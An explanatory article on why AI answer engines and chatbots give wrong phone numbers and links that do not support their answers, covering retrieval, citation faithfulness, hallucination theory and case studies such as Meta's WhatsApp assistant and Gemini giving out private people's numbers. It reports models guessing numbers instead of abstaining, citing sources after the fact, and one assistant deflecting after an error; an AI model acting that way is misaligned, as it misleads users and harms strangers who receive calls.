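# Wrong phone numbers and unsupporting links in AI answers to practical questions

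## How an AI system produces an answer with links

An answer engine is a system that replies to a query with generated text and links. Examples include Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the ordinary results on a search page, and chatbots with web search. People ask these systems all sorts of questions, including very small ones, like what number to call for the pharmacy. The reply gives the phone number in a sentence, with a link to a web page next to it. The link is a large part of the appeal because it seems to let anyone who doubts the number check it.

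A lot of people see such answers. Google has put the audience of AI Overviews at more than two billion. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States over 40 days in the spring of 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Every overview had at least one link, and the median was eight. (About half of the searches concerned sports, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a search for a clinic brings up an overview.)

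### What a language model does

Suppose someone needs the number of the Quillmere Clinic, an invented clinic whose number is 555-0142. *555 Line Numbers*, from NANPA, which administers phone numbers in North America, lists 555-0100 to 555-0199 as fictitious numbers for entertainment and advertising. In this example, three web pages mention the clinic. Its contact page gives 555-0142. An old directory gives 555-0187, which was right until the clinic moved. A local news story about the new waiting room gives no number.

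An answer engine writes its sentences with a language model, a program that predicts text in small pieces called tokens, one after another. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and averages about four characters of English. The model produces a phone number token by token, like any other text. Depending on the encoding, 555-0142 might be the four tokens "555", "-", "014" and "2".

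Training makes the predictions good. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's completions are close to random. Over millions of sentences, the training process adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until likely completions get high probabilities. Because "right", "around" and "back" all fit, the choice among them is partly random, and the same question can get different answers on different occasions. Such variation is fine in prose, but changing even one digit of a phone number, such as the final 2 to a 3, makes it a different number.

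OpenAI also writes that its models keep no copies of the text they train on, but a model can still reproduce a string from that text. In the same article, OpenAI says that it removes duplicates from the data to lower the risk of repetition, and that answers sometimes include personal information that appears many times on the public internet. A model has a fair chance of giving the right number for a national helpline if that number is on thousands of pages, but probably not for the Quillmere Clinic, which has two conflicting pages.

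A chatbot that answers from memory uses only the question and its own parameters. It can still produce a phone number, because digits are the likely continuation of "The clinic's number is". Readers can't tell by looking whether this is a memorised number, which appeared in the training data, or an invented number, which the model generated without any training document having given it as the clinic's.

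### From the question to the link

An answer engine adds retrieval, which means it searches for pages and gives their text to the language model. This combination is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Google uses "grounding" as another word for RAG in its guide for website owners. It helps to use the term more strictly and call an answer grounded only if the model generated it from the retrieved text and added nothing beyond that text.

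A chatbot that has web search can still answer from memory. According to Google's documentation for developers who build on its Gemini models, the model first analyses the question to determine whether a search would improve the answer. OpenAI describes the same option for its web search tool, though some of its specialised search models always search. When a chatbot has not searched, the main clue is that its answer has no links.

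If the search goes ahead, the model writes the queries. It may write several at once, a technique Google calls query fan-out. Google's example is a question about a lawn full of weeds, which might lead to separate searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. The question about the clinic might lead to "Quillmere Clinic phone number", "Quillmere Clinic contact" and "Quillmere Clinic appointments".

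Then the system selects pages. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) explains that, for AI Overviews, a customised Gemini model works with Google's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. Answers can also include details of local businesses, and Google advises owners to keep a business profile with it for that purpose. A clinic's number might therefore come from a database record rather than a retrieved page. The selected pages also differ from the usual search results. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews linked to did not appear on the first page of results for the same search.

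The model receives text, and often only some of the text on a page. OpenAI lets developers choose whether the model gets a low, medium or high amount of search material. Research systems tend to cut pages into short passages. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, cut Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens, retrieved 30 for each question, reranked them and gave the model the top five. A system like that can find a clinic's contact page and still not give the model the phone number, because the passage containing it may not be among those selected.

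The model then writes its answer by the same token-by-token prediction as before, but with the retrieved passages in its input. If one of them contains "Call us on 555-0142", those digits become far more probable than any others, which is why retrieval helps so much. In the basic design, however, no separate mechanism copies the number from the page into the answer, and the parameters that would have produced some number without the page still affect the output. Developers use training and instructions to keep the model to its sources. For AI Mode, a more conversational version of Google's search, Google described a training method that rewards statements that are likely to be accurate and that the model's inputs support.

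The last step is adding the links, and OpenAI's guide to citations describes one common method. Each retrieved source has a short identifier. The model writes that identifier inside a special marker, usually at the end of a sentence or paragraph, and ordinary software then turns the markers into links. The model therefore predicts which source to cite, just as it predicts the digits of a phone number. The guide recommends telling the model to cite only sources that directly support the text and never to invent an identifier. These instructions are needed because the format doesn't guarantee either.

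Google's system gives the developer the answer and a list of annotations. Each annotation links a stretch of the text, identified by its start and end character positions, to a web address. In Google's own example, the answer is two sentences about the 2024 European football championship. The sentence about Spain beating England 2-1 links to Al Jazeera, and the one about Spain's record fourth title links to UEFA, the sport's European governing body. For the clinic, the answer would be one sentence, "The Quillmere Clinic's number is 555-0142", ideally with a link to the contact page.

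Wallat and colleagues describe other systems, in which the model writes the whole answer before a later step searches for documents to attach to it. These links can't show where the answer came from, because the search happens after the answer is written. Even when a model writes its own citations, it often consults more pages than it cites, according to OpenAI.

### Correct, supported and faithful

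"Is this answer reliable?" turns out to be three questions, and it's easy to slide from one to another.

An answer is *correct* if it is true. A phone number, for example, is correct if it reaches the organisation the caller asked about. An answer is *supported* if the linked page states it, whether or not it is true. A citation is *faithful* if it links to the page the model drew the statement from.

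The research literature uses these words somewhat differently. Wallat and colleagues call support "citation correctness", which is easy to confuse with the correctness of the answer. They formally define a citation as faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal influence on it. For phone numbers it is easier to leave out the support condition, because a model can take a number from the right page and get a digit wrong, and the link still accurately shows where the number came from.

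The clinic shows how the three come apart. Its true number, again, is 555-0142.

| Number in the answer | Where the digits came from | Page behind the link | Correct | Supported | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 555-0142 | Contact page | Contact page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 555-0142 | The model's training | Contact page | Yes | Yes | No |
| 555-0142 | Contact page | News story | Yes | No | No |
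| 555-0187 | Old directory | Old directory | No | Yes | Yes |
| 555-0124 | Contact page, with two digits swapped | Contact page | No | No | Yes |
| 555-0163 | Nowhere; the model composed it | Contact page | No | No | No |

The technology news site TechSpot reported that researchers found some AI Overviews that were wrong even though the link directly below had the right information, some that were accurate but cited inaccurate sources, and some that linked to pages with nothing relevant on them.

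In the second row, a caller would notice nothing wrong, because the number works and the page confirms it. But the model produced the answer from its parameters and then attached a document that happens to fit, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. Their example is the capital of Germany. One retrieved document says that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that already learned "Berlin" in training may cite the first document, in which case the citation looks perfect, or it may cite the second because the word occurs there.

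*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes a small open model doing the second of these. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

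Faithfulness matters even when the number works, mostly because it affects whether readers can trust the next one. A model that takes a clinic's number from its training and finds a link afterwards can do the same when the number from its training is out of date. The same process produces both answers, so the correct one gives the reader unearned confidence in the wrong one.

Of the three properties, a reader who opens the link can directly check only support. If the page is the clinic's own, support is also excellent evidence of correctness. If it is an old directory, the reader sees 555-0187 in both places and doesn't learn that the number is wrong until they call and someone else answers. The reader can't check faithfulness, because the first two rows of the table look identical to them. To test it, researchers have to alter the documents and see where the citation goes.

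### The argument for trusting a linked answer

The usual case for relying on an answer engine is that its answers come from web pages and carry links to them, so that anyone can check. Spelled out for the clinic, it needs four premises:

1. Retrieval found a page with the right number on it.
2. The answer copies the number from that page.
3. The link leads to that page.
4. The reader opens the page and looks.

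If the first two conditions hold, the number is correct and the caller will get through without clicking on anything. If the second and third hold, the answer is supported and the citation is faithful. The fourth depends on a person rather than a machine, and without it the answer could have been checked but wasn't.

Each of the four premises is plausible, but none follows from the others. If, for illustration, each held 95% of the time, independently of the rest, all four would hold about 81% of the time. This figure slightly understates the argument's strength, because the later premises can make up for a failure of the second. If the model gets a digit wrong but links to the contact page, a reader who checks the page will still find the right number. The other premises can't make up for a failure of the first in the same way. If the page itself is wrong, a reader who checks an accurate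 copy against it will find the same wrong number.

*AI Overviews*, a Google blog post of May 2024, contains the strongest form of the argument that drawing on search results keeps AI answers accurate. It appeared after a week in which people had shared screenshots of absurd overviews, including one on how many rocks to eat. Google wrote that AI Overviews differ from chatbots because they don't simply generate text from training data. The model works with the search ranking systems, and the feature is "built to only show information that is backed up by top web results". For this reason, according to Google, AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate' or make things up" as other products based on large language models might. To hallucinate here means to produce a plausible statement that is false or has no source.

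This is a better argument than a bare assurance of quality because Google describes a mechanism and admits to errors. Google says wrong overviews usually result from a misread query, a misread nuance on a web page, or a shortage of good pages on the subject. The overview about rocks was wrong for the last reason. Hardly anyone had written seriously on the question, and the overview linked to a satirical piece that had ended up on the site of a geological software provider. In the terms above, that answer was supported but not correct. Google added that in its tests AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts from web pages that it has long shown above its results. If all this also applies to phone numbers, a caller who gets a wrong one should usually be able to trace it to a page that is wrong or that the model misread.

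Google repeated the claim in March 2025 and said that it sets a higher bar for sources on "Your Money or Your Life" queries, its label for searches where the quality of information is critically important. A search for a clinic is plausibly one of these. The model has changed since then, and Gemini 3 became the default for AI Overviews worldwide in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). Google's claim compares the feature with other products and is qualified by "generally", but Google gave no rate of unsupported statements with it. Xu and colleagues have since found that 11.0% of the claims they checked were unsupported.

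Google warns in its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes". It advises people to check important information in more than one place and to click the links to supporting pages.

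## Numbers that come from the model and not from a page

The second premise in the argument for trusting a linked answer was that the answer copies its number from the page. This is easy when retrieval has found the number, because the model only has to repeat digits already in its input. But if the system skipped the search or missed the right passage, or if the clinic publishes no number, any digits in the answer come from the model's parameters.

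Phone numbers are among the worst things to get from the model itself instead of a web page. No rule links an organisation to its number, most numbers appear rarely in the text that models train on, and one wrong digit makes the whole number useless.

### What one wrong digit costs

Suppose a model writes a ten-digit phone number and each digit independently has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about four in ten phone numbers would contain an error. To get the whole number right 99% of the time, the model would need about 99.9% accuracy on each digit.

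Models write tokens, which can hold several digits, but this grouping doesn't make a phone number more likely to be right if the accuracy per digit stays the same. A ten-digit number might be split into four tokens, three with three digits each and one with the last digit. If each digit is 95% likely to be right, a three-digit token is right about 86% of the time and the full number about 60% of the time, the same as if the model wrote one digit at a time. If each token were 95% likely to be right, the full number would be right about 81% of the time, but that assumes a better model, because a three-digit token has 999 wrong alternatives and a single digit has only nine.

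Real errors aren't independent. If a model has learned a number well, the first few digits make the rest nearly certain. With an obscure local number, the model can easily predict the opening digits because the area code goes with the town, but the last ones are hard. A model that always got the first six of ten digits right and had no information about the last four would average 6.4 correct digits, but would get the whole number right only once in 10,000 attempts. Its wrong numbers would also look convincing to anyone who recognises the area code.

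Most text is still usable with a small error in it. A visitor can find a street from a misspelt name, but a phone number has to be exactly right. Payment card numbers end in a check digit, calculated from the other digits, so a website can reject most typing errors before anyone pays. Phone numbers have no check digit, so a reader can't tell from the number alone that it is wrong, and may find out only when somebody answers.

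### Facts that follow no pattern

A model can spell a word it has seldom seen because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out the last four digits of the Quillmere Clinic's number from text about other clinics. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, calls such facts arbitrary and gives the example of statements about who ate what, when, where and why. If an arbitrary fact is missing from the training data, no rule can recover it.

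Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a more general result on this idea. It concerns base models, which have been pretrained on a large body of text but have not had the post-training that turns them into usable assistants. The proof compares two tasks, writing true statements and telling true statements from false ones.

Imagine a pile of statements. Half are true and come from the training data, and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every string. Count a statement as true if its probability is above a certain threshold (one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods), and as false otherwise. Some statements will land on the wrong side. Kalai and colleagues prove that when the same model writes freely, its error rate obeys

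error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, so the middle term is tiny when plausible falsehoods far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the strings above the threshold and their total probability in the language it learned from. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

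If the true statements in the pile are arbitrary facts that the model never encountered, it can do no better than chance at telling them from the false ones. Its sorting error is then close to one half. Doubling that gives an error rate close to one, so a calibrated model that makes statements of this sort will nearly always be wrong.

The researchers use an estimator from Alan Turing to predict how often a model will face such facts. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 statements of clinics' phone numbers, and 200 of them are about clinics that appear only once. Then roughly 20% of further questions of the same kind will be about clinics that don't appear in the training data. A base model's hallucination rate should therefore be at least about the share of facts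 seen once. In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The proof uses the number of facts that appear only once in the training data to estimate how many other facts are missing from it. This does not mean that models get the facts that appear once wrong.

The 20% is also a rounded figure. The full theorem, which holds with at least 99% probability, subtracts some corrections from the share of facts seen once. The largest is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples this is about 12 percentage points, so a 20% share would guarantee an error rate of only about 8%. With 100 million examples it is about 1.5 points. Another correction accounts for lucky guesses and depends on the number of possible wrong answers. A birthday has 364, which takes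 off about half a point. A phone number with eight unknown digits has 99,999,999, so the correction is practically zero.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of this work, contrasts birthdays with the capitals of countries. Models rarely get capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training data. A national helpline's number also appears many times, but a village clinic's number may appear only once, like the birthday of a person mentioned only in an obituary.

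### How far the theorem reaches

There are several objections to using this to explain wrong phone numbers in real products, and the researchers raised some of them themselves.

Most importantly, only base models have to err. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. Such a model would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, but that shouldn't matter to someone who wants a pharmacy's number. The theorem explains where the pressure to invent numbers comes from, but it doesn't excuse a company for selling a model that invents them.

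The theorem also assumes that each answer is random, independent of the others, and can be written in only one way. Real phone numbers share area codes, branches of a chain may share a switchboard, and the same number appears with spaces, hyphens or a country code. Shared area codes make the first digits easier to predict, but not the last ones. According to Kalai and colleagues, multiple formats should, if anything, produce more errors. Mistakes in the training data, such as those in old business directories, should also produce more errors, but the theorem assumes there are none.

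*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on the earlier Kalai and Vempala bounds, separates two claims that people often confuse: that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, and that its hallucination rate is close to the probability of meeting an unseen fact. The second claim needs extra assumptions, including that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than any other. The rate matters most to callers, because an answer engine that gets one phone number in five wrong is much less useful than one that gets one in 5,000 wrong. The theorem can't be used to determine which of these rates a particular engine has.

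Once a page with the number is in the model's input, the number is no longer an unknown fact, so the bound on unseen facts doesn't apply to how accurately the model copies it. The second premise is therefore reasonably well supported whenever retrieval has supplied the number. The remaining question is why a model without the number would write one anyway.

### Why models guess

Post-training should teach a model to say when it doesn't know a phone number. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens too rarely because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave some. When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, even a phone number with one chance in 100 million of being right has a higher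 expected score than "I don't know".

Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. The instructions would name a confidence level t. A correct answer would get 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and an error would cost t/(1 − t) points. It then pays to answer only when the chance of being right is above t. Take the ten-digit number from before, with its 60% chance of being right:

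| Confidence level t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Choosing a row for a phone number means judging how much harm a wrong one does. A wrong number wastes the caller's time and can disturb a stranger who never asked the system for anything, so the lower rows look about right.

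In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues tested the argument on four models that were at or near the frontier in late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who judged by accuracy alone would reject it. When they included the scoring rule in the questions, all four models scored better with the safeguard at every penalty for wrong answers.

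The same experiment showed how overconfident the models were. Although the instructions stated the penalty for an error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a program would have scored by replying "I don't know" 4,326 times.

That is good evidence that ordinary grading favours guessing, and that these models guessed too much. It is weaker evidence that the first caused the second. The experiment compared ways of scoring finished models, and nobody trained a model under the new scoring to see whether it invented less. The paper also contains a partial counterexample. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every SimpleQA question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, yet it narrowly beats GPT-5-mini on accuracy. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, and OpenAI released it anyway. So a developer can resist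 the leaderboards when it wants to. (Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and a theory that blames the whole field's exams is a comfortable one for a company whose models fail them. That doesn't make it wrong.)

Customers' dislike of being turned away would also explain the same facts. Someone on a railway platform who asks for a helpline wants a number, and a chatbot that declines looks broken next to one that answers. This pressure would remain even if every benchmark changed its scoring.

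Web search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval lowers hallucination rates, but they note that the grading "still rewards guessing whenever search fails to yield a confident answer". Well-known numbers are on many pages and easy to find, so the searches that fail are mostly for obscure organisations, whose numbers the model is also least likely to have learned.

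### How likely a made-up number is to ring

When a language model invents a phone number, the number usually follows the ordinary local format and isn't necessarily limited to the ranges filmmakers use because they reach nobody. The chance that it belongs to a real person depends on what share of possible numbers is in use.

A British mobile number picked at random has roughly a one in nine chance of being in use, based on figures from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Ofcom's numbering plan reserves numbers starting with 071 to 075 and 077 to 079 for mobile phones. Eight more digits follow each of these eight prefixes, which makes 800 million possible numbers. The country has somewhat under 90 million active mobile subscriptions, or about 11% of that total.

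The true figure is probably higher for numbers that a model invents, because the model will favour the opening digits that are most common in its training data, and operators have already assigned many numbers that start with those digits. In Spain, the figure is much higher even if every well-formed number is equally likely to be invented. Mobile numbers there have nine digits and start with 6 or with 71 to 74, which allows 140 million numbers. The national regulator, the CNMC, counts roughly 60 million mobile lines, so more than four in ten well-formed numbers are in service.

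### Telling invented numbers from memorised ones

When an AI answer gives a stranger's phone number that didn't come from a page, the model may have invented a number that happens to be in use, or memorised a real one and attached it to the wrong organisation. Neither the caller nor the person who answers can tell which happened, but the two errors need different fixes. Removing someone's number from the training data helps keep the model from memorising it, but doesn't stop it from inventing numbers.

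The clearest example of memorisation is Meta AI giving out a journalist's phone number as its own. Futurism reports that Rob Price, a technology correspondent at Business Insider, began getting WhatsApp messages from strangers in South America who thought he was Meta AI, the chatbot built into WhatsApp. Users had asked the chatbot for its phone number, and it had given them his. Price had written roughly 300 stories that mentioned Facebook and included his work number so that readers could send him tips. Meta replied that it had trained the chatbot on public information from the web, so his number may have been in the training data. Seeing the same number close to the word "Facebook" in 300 documents would make a model likely to make this mistake.

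Similar names may have the same effect with less repetition. In hey.paris' *CBA has been naughty, and too reliant on their AI boyfriend*, a director of a company called Secret Lab describes how a customer of the Australian bank CBA asked the bank for the phone number of Secretlab, an unrelated chair maker. A bank employee asked ChatGPT and passed on the number it gave, which belonged to one of Secret Lab's directors. Here too the number was real but was for the wrong organisation, although ChatGPT may have got it from a web search instead of its training.

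A model can memorise text without seeing hundreds of copies of it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to reproduce names, phone numbers and other strings that each appeared in only one training document, though some were repeated many times within it. A model may therefore reproduce a phone number that was online only once.

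Asking for the same number repeatedly can help outsiders tell whether a model invented it. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that an invented answer tends to change from one attempt to the next because no stable belief lies behind it. Kalai and colleagues saw this when they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday three times. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. A memorised number should stay the same. To run the test, one would switch off web search, ask for the same organisation's number a hundred times in fresh conversations, and count how often each answer appears.

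The companies that run chatbots may be able to tell from their logs whether the system searched before answering and which passages it gave the model. They can also search their training data for the number. A chatbot's own explanation of where it got a number is very weak evidence, because the model generates the explanation the same way it generated the number.

### PayBox: a number that was online once

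Eileen Guo of *MIT Technology Review* reported in May 2026 on people whose phone numbers chatbots had been giving out. According to Gizmodo's (2026) account of the article, one was a software developer in Israel who started getting customer service calls because Gemini had presented his number as a WhatsApp contact for PayBox, a payment app. PayBox has no WhatsApp line. The developer's number had appeared online once, in 2015.

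The question had no right answer, so the only correct response was to decline to give one. Kalai and colleagues expect trouble in this situation, because better knowledge or search can't find a number that doesn't exist.

The number's appearance online in 2015 is some evidence that the model memorised it, but far from proof. Many private numbers are online somewhere, such as in an old advertisement or a sports club's contact list. Suppose, for illustration, that this is true of one mobile number in four. Then a quarter of invented numbers that happen to reach somebody would also be online, so finding a particular number there should raise the odds of memorisation by a factor of four at most.

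To work out where the number came from, it would help more to know what the 2015 page said and whether Gemini gives the same number when it can't search. If the page mentioned payments, an app, or anything else a model could connect with PayBox, memorisation becomes much more likely. Otherwise the case stays open. If Gemini gives the number only with search switched on, it was probably reading the old page directly rather than inventing the number or recalling it from training.

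### TransPennine Express: five digits in common

In June 2025 a man trying to get to Manchester by train asked Meta's WhatsApp assistant for the helpline of TransPennine Express, a British rail company. According to The Guardian's *‘It’s terrifying’: WhatsApp AI helper mistakenly shares user’s number* (2025), the assistant gave him the mobile number of an unconnected WhatsApp user and then tried to change the subject. Meta said in its defence that the number was publicly available and had the same first five digits as TransPennine Express's customer service number.

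Nobody could have told from the format alone that the number was wrong, because rail companies use mobile-style numbers for WhatsApp. Northern, another train operator in the same region, has one for its automated service.

Meta's two points support different explanations. The number was public, which suggests that the model memorised it, though this explanation has the same weakness as in the PayBox case. The five shared digits suggest that the model had learned at least the beginning of the right number. All British mobile numbers start with 07, and the next three digits can take 800 values, so two unrelated numbers would share their first five digits about once in 800 times if every combination were equally common. Operators use some combinations more than others, and a model is more likely to produce the common ones, so a coincidence is more likely than that, but still fairly unlikely.

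A model writes from left to right, and each token depends on those before it. It could have started with the first five digits of the correct number, which it had learned imperfectly, and then continued with a different number that begins the same way and that it had learned better. Or it could have started correctly and made up the remaining six digits, which allow a million possible numbers, many of them belonging to someone. Meta could tell these apart by checking how much probability the model gives to each token. A memorised ending should be close to certain after its first digits, while an invented one should have several plausible alternatives at every step. The first explanation also requires the man's number to be in the training data, though finding it there wouldn't be enough to confirm that explanation.

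Whether the model made up the number or copied it affects what to call the event. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes it as a disclosure of personal data. If the model made up the last six digits, it didn't leak the number, though the man whose number it was would have received the same unwanted attention either way.

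### The Spanish engineer: the same number again and again

*El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes the most recent and most puzzling case. Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer, received at least eight calls or messages meant for businesses between August and October 2026. The first was from an angry woman who wanted a refund from an online pharmacy. She sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, one of Google's models, gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Others wanted a treatment at a clinic, a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes in Toledo and a place to get a car cleaned. Where Fernando could trace the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash, but in one case ChatGPT had given his number, next to text in Cyrillic, to a Russian man looking for work as a restaurant cook.

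*ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) gives two rival explanations. Fernando, who has had the number since 2021, suspects that it used to belong to a company, and Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the assistants are picking up numbers that certain pages associate with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, instead suggests that a model could have generated the number without any business record behind it. He told *El País* that language models don't produce digits perfectly at random, so some combinations can keep coming up. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026), Google also attributed the error to a possible hallucination, and an ordinary search for the number found nothing.

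Bad luck can't explain the calls. Suppose chatbots had given out ten million invented Spanish mobile numbers, each picked at random from the 140 million possible ones, and every recipient had called. The chance that anyone would get eight or more of those calls is about two in a million. Either the number was written down somewhere, or the chatbots' digits were very far from random.

Hernández-Orallo's explanation requires only a modest bias toward certain digits. A Spanish mobile number has eight digits after the opening 6. If a model chose each digit evenly, any particular string would come up once in 100 million attempts. If the most likely digit at each position had a 30% chance instead of 10%, the most likely string would come up about once in 15,000 attempts, and at 50% it would come up once in 256. The bias multiplies across the digits, by the same arithmetic that turned 95% accuracy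 into 60%. This also explains why the businesses had nothing in common, because a model would produce its most likely number for a pharmacy or a bike shop whenever it had no better one.

The ChatGPT case fits this less well. Gemini and ChatGPT are different models from different companies, and both would have to tend to produce the same nine digits, despite the Cyrillic. That isn't impossible, since both were trained on much of the same web, but a page in both sets of training data is a simpler explanation. But a former owner in one line of business wouldn't account for pharmacies, mangoes and a restaurant, so the page would have to be something like a directory that listed one number for many firms. The empty search result also counts against a page, though only a little, because a page that disappeared years ago can survive in training data.

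The two explanations could also combine if a model saw the number a few times as a Spanish company's contact and now defaults to it as a generic business number. From the published facts, a written source looks slightly more likely than digit habits alone. But this rests largely on one conversation with ChatGPT, and a second one would help more than further argument.

Some of the evidence would be easy to get. The phone operator presumably knows who, if anyone, had the number before 2021. Anyone with access to Gemini Flash could switch off search and ask for the numbers of a few thousand Spanish businesses that don't exist. If Fernando's number keeps appearing, along with others that differ from it by a digit or two, the model tends to produce digits in that pattern. If only his exact number appears, the model has probably memorised it. If it never appears without search, it may have been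 on a page, and Google's record of the passages that Gemini received when the woman asked about her pharmacy could show whether it was.

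## Numbers copied from a page that is wrong

Retrieval gives the model a page to copy from, but that doesn't help if the page has the wrong number. If the model copies the number from the Quillmere Clinic's old directory entry and cites that entry, the source supports the answer, but the caller still reaches whoever has that number now.

The first premise, that retrieval found a page with the right number on it, fails in roughly four ways. Some numbers are out of date. Some belong to another branch, or to an organisation with a similar name. Some come from directories that didn't get them from the organisation being looked up. Fraudsters put others online.

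### Numbers that used to be right

In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) describes asking several chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave him a number he no longer has, which he had used for many years before moving to Australia. It had apparently found the number in a PDF of a public records request he sent in 2016 to the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency.

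That PDF correctly records the number Novak had ten years ago, and nobody has any reason to update a letter that old. ChatGPT added that it couldn't verify whether the number was still current, which is a fair warning for an answer that rests on one old document. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give his private number. Refusing is probably better when the number belongs to a private person, but it doesn't help someone who needs a clinic's number.

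Businesses change their numbers too. If, for illustration, 5% of organisations did so each year, only about 60% of ten-year-old pages would still have the right number. The text given to the model may not show the page's age, because a short passage cut from the middle can include the number but not the date at the top.

An organisation's own documents can contain outdated phone numbers. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes a traveller who needed to change flights for a group of six and found that the Swiss International Air Lines number on their tickets no longer worked. The airline's chat window showed 47 people ahead of her, so she searched Google and called the number it displayed. She reached a fraudster, who got her to authorise a $4,500 charge, which American Express blocked. An outdated number can lead to harm even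 when the caller soon discovers the error, because she may then search for another number and find a fraudulent one.

### The right number for somebody else

When Novak asked ChatGPT for another number for Matt Novak in California, it gave him the number of a different Matt Novak, in the Los Angeles area. This also happens to companies. Android Authority's *Think twice about using numbers supplied by Google's AI Overviews* (2025) mentions a Reddit user who complained that an AI Overview was directing another company's customers to the user's client.

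In these cases, the page may be accurate but about a different organization from the one the user asked about. Suppose a user asks for the Quillmere Clinic's number, and an answer engine gives 555-0119 with a link to the contact page of the Quillmere Dental Clinic, an unrelated practice that has that number. The page doesn't support the answer, because it lists the number as the dentist's. But a reader who only compares the digits will find a match under a similar name. Checking the source properly also means reading whose number it is, which is easy to overlook when looking for the digits.

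A large organisation can also have several numbers, only one of which is useful to the caller. This was part of the problem with Swiggy.

### Swiggy: no number to find

Swiggy is an Indian delivery company, and Instamart is its grocery service. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* recounts a Reddit post about the poster's friend, whose Instamart order had gone missing. The friend searched for "Swiggy customer care number", got a number and called it. The person who answered asked the friend to share their screen and accept a payment request through UPI, India's instant payment system. The friend learned only afterwards that Instamart offered help by chat and had no phone line.

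A Reddit post about a friend is weak evidence, but other people could check what Google showed. Tech Edition's *Google's AI results show fake support numbers, raising scam concerns* (2025) describes a search in AI Mode that returned three phone numbers as customer service contacts for Swiggy, after a statement that the company "primarily" resolves problems in its app. One number was for businesses joining Swiggy as partners. The other two were in no official directory, and a misled customer had already named one of them in a complaint. Swiggy stated on its website that it had no official customer care phone lines and warned people about fake numbers.

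The correct answer had been online for years. In 2020 Swiggy was warning customers that any customer care number they came across was fake, according to Inspire2Rise's *Swiggy's Advisory against Fraudsters posing as Customer Care executives* (2020). AI Mode seems to have blended the two kinds of page. It kept the gist of Swiggy's statement, weakened it with "primarily", and added the numbers. A person who read both pages would probably see that they contradict each other, and that Swiggy is the better authority on whether it has a phone line.

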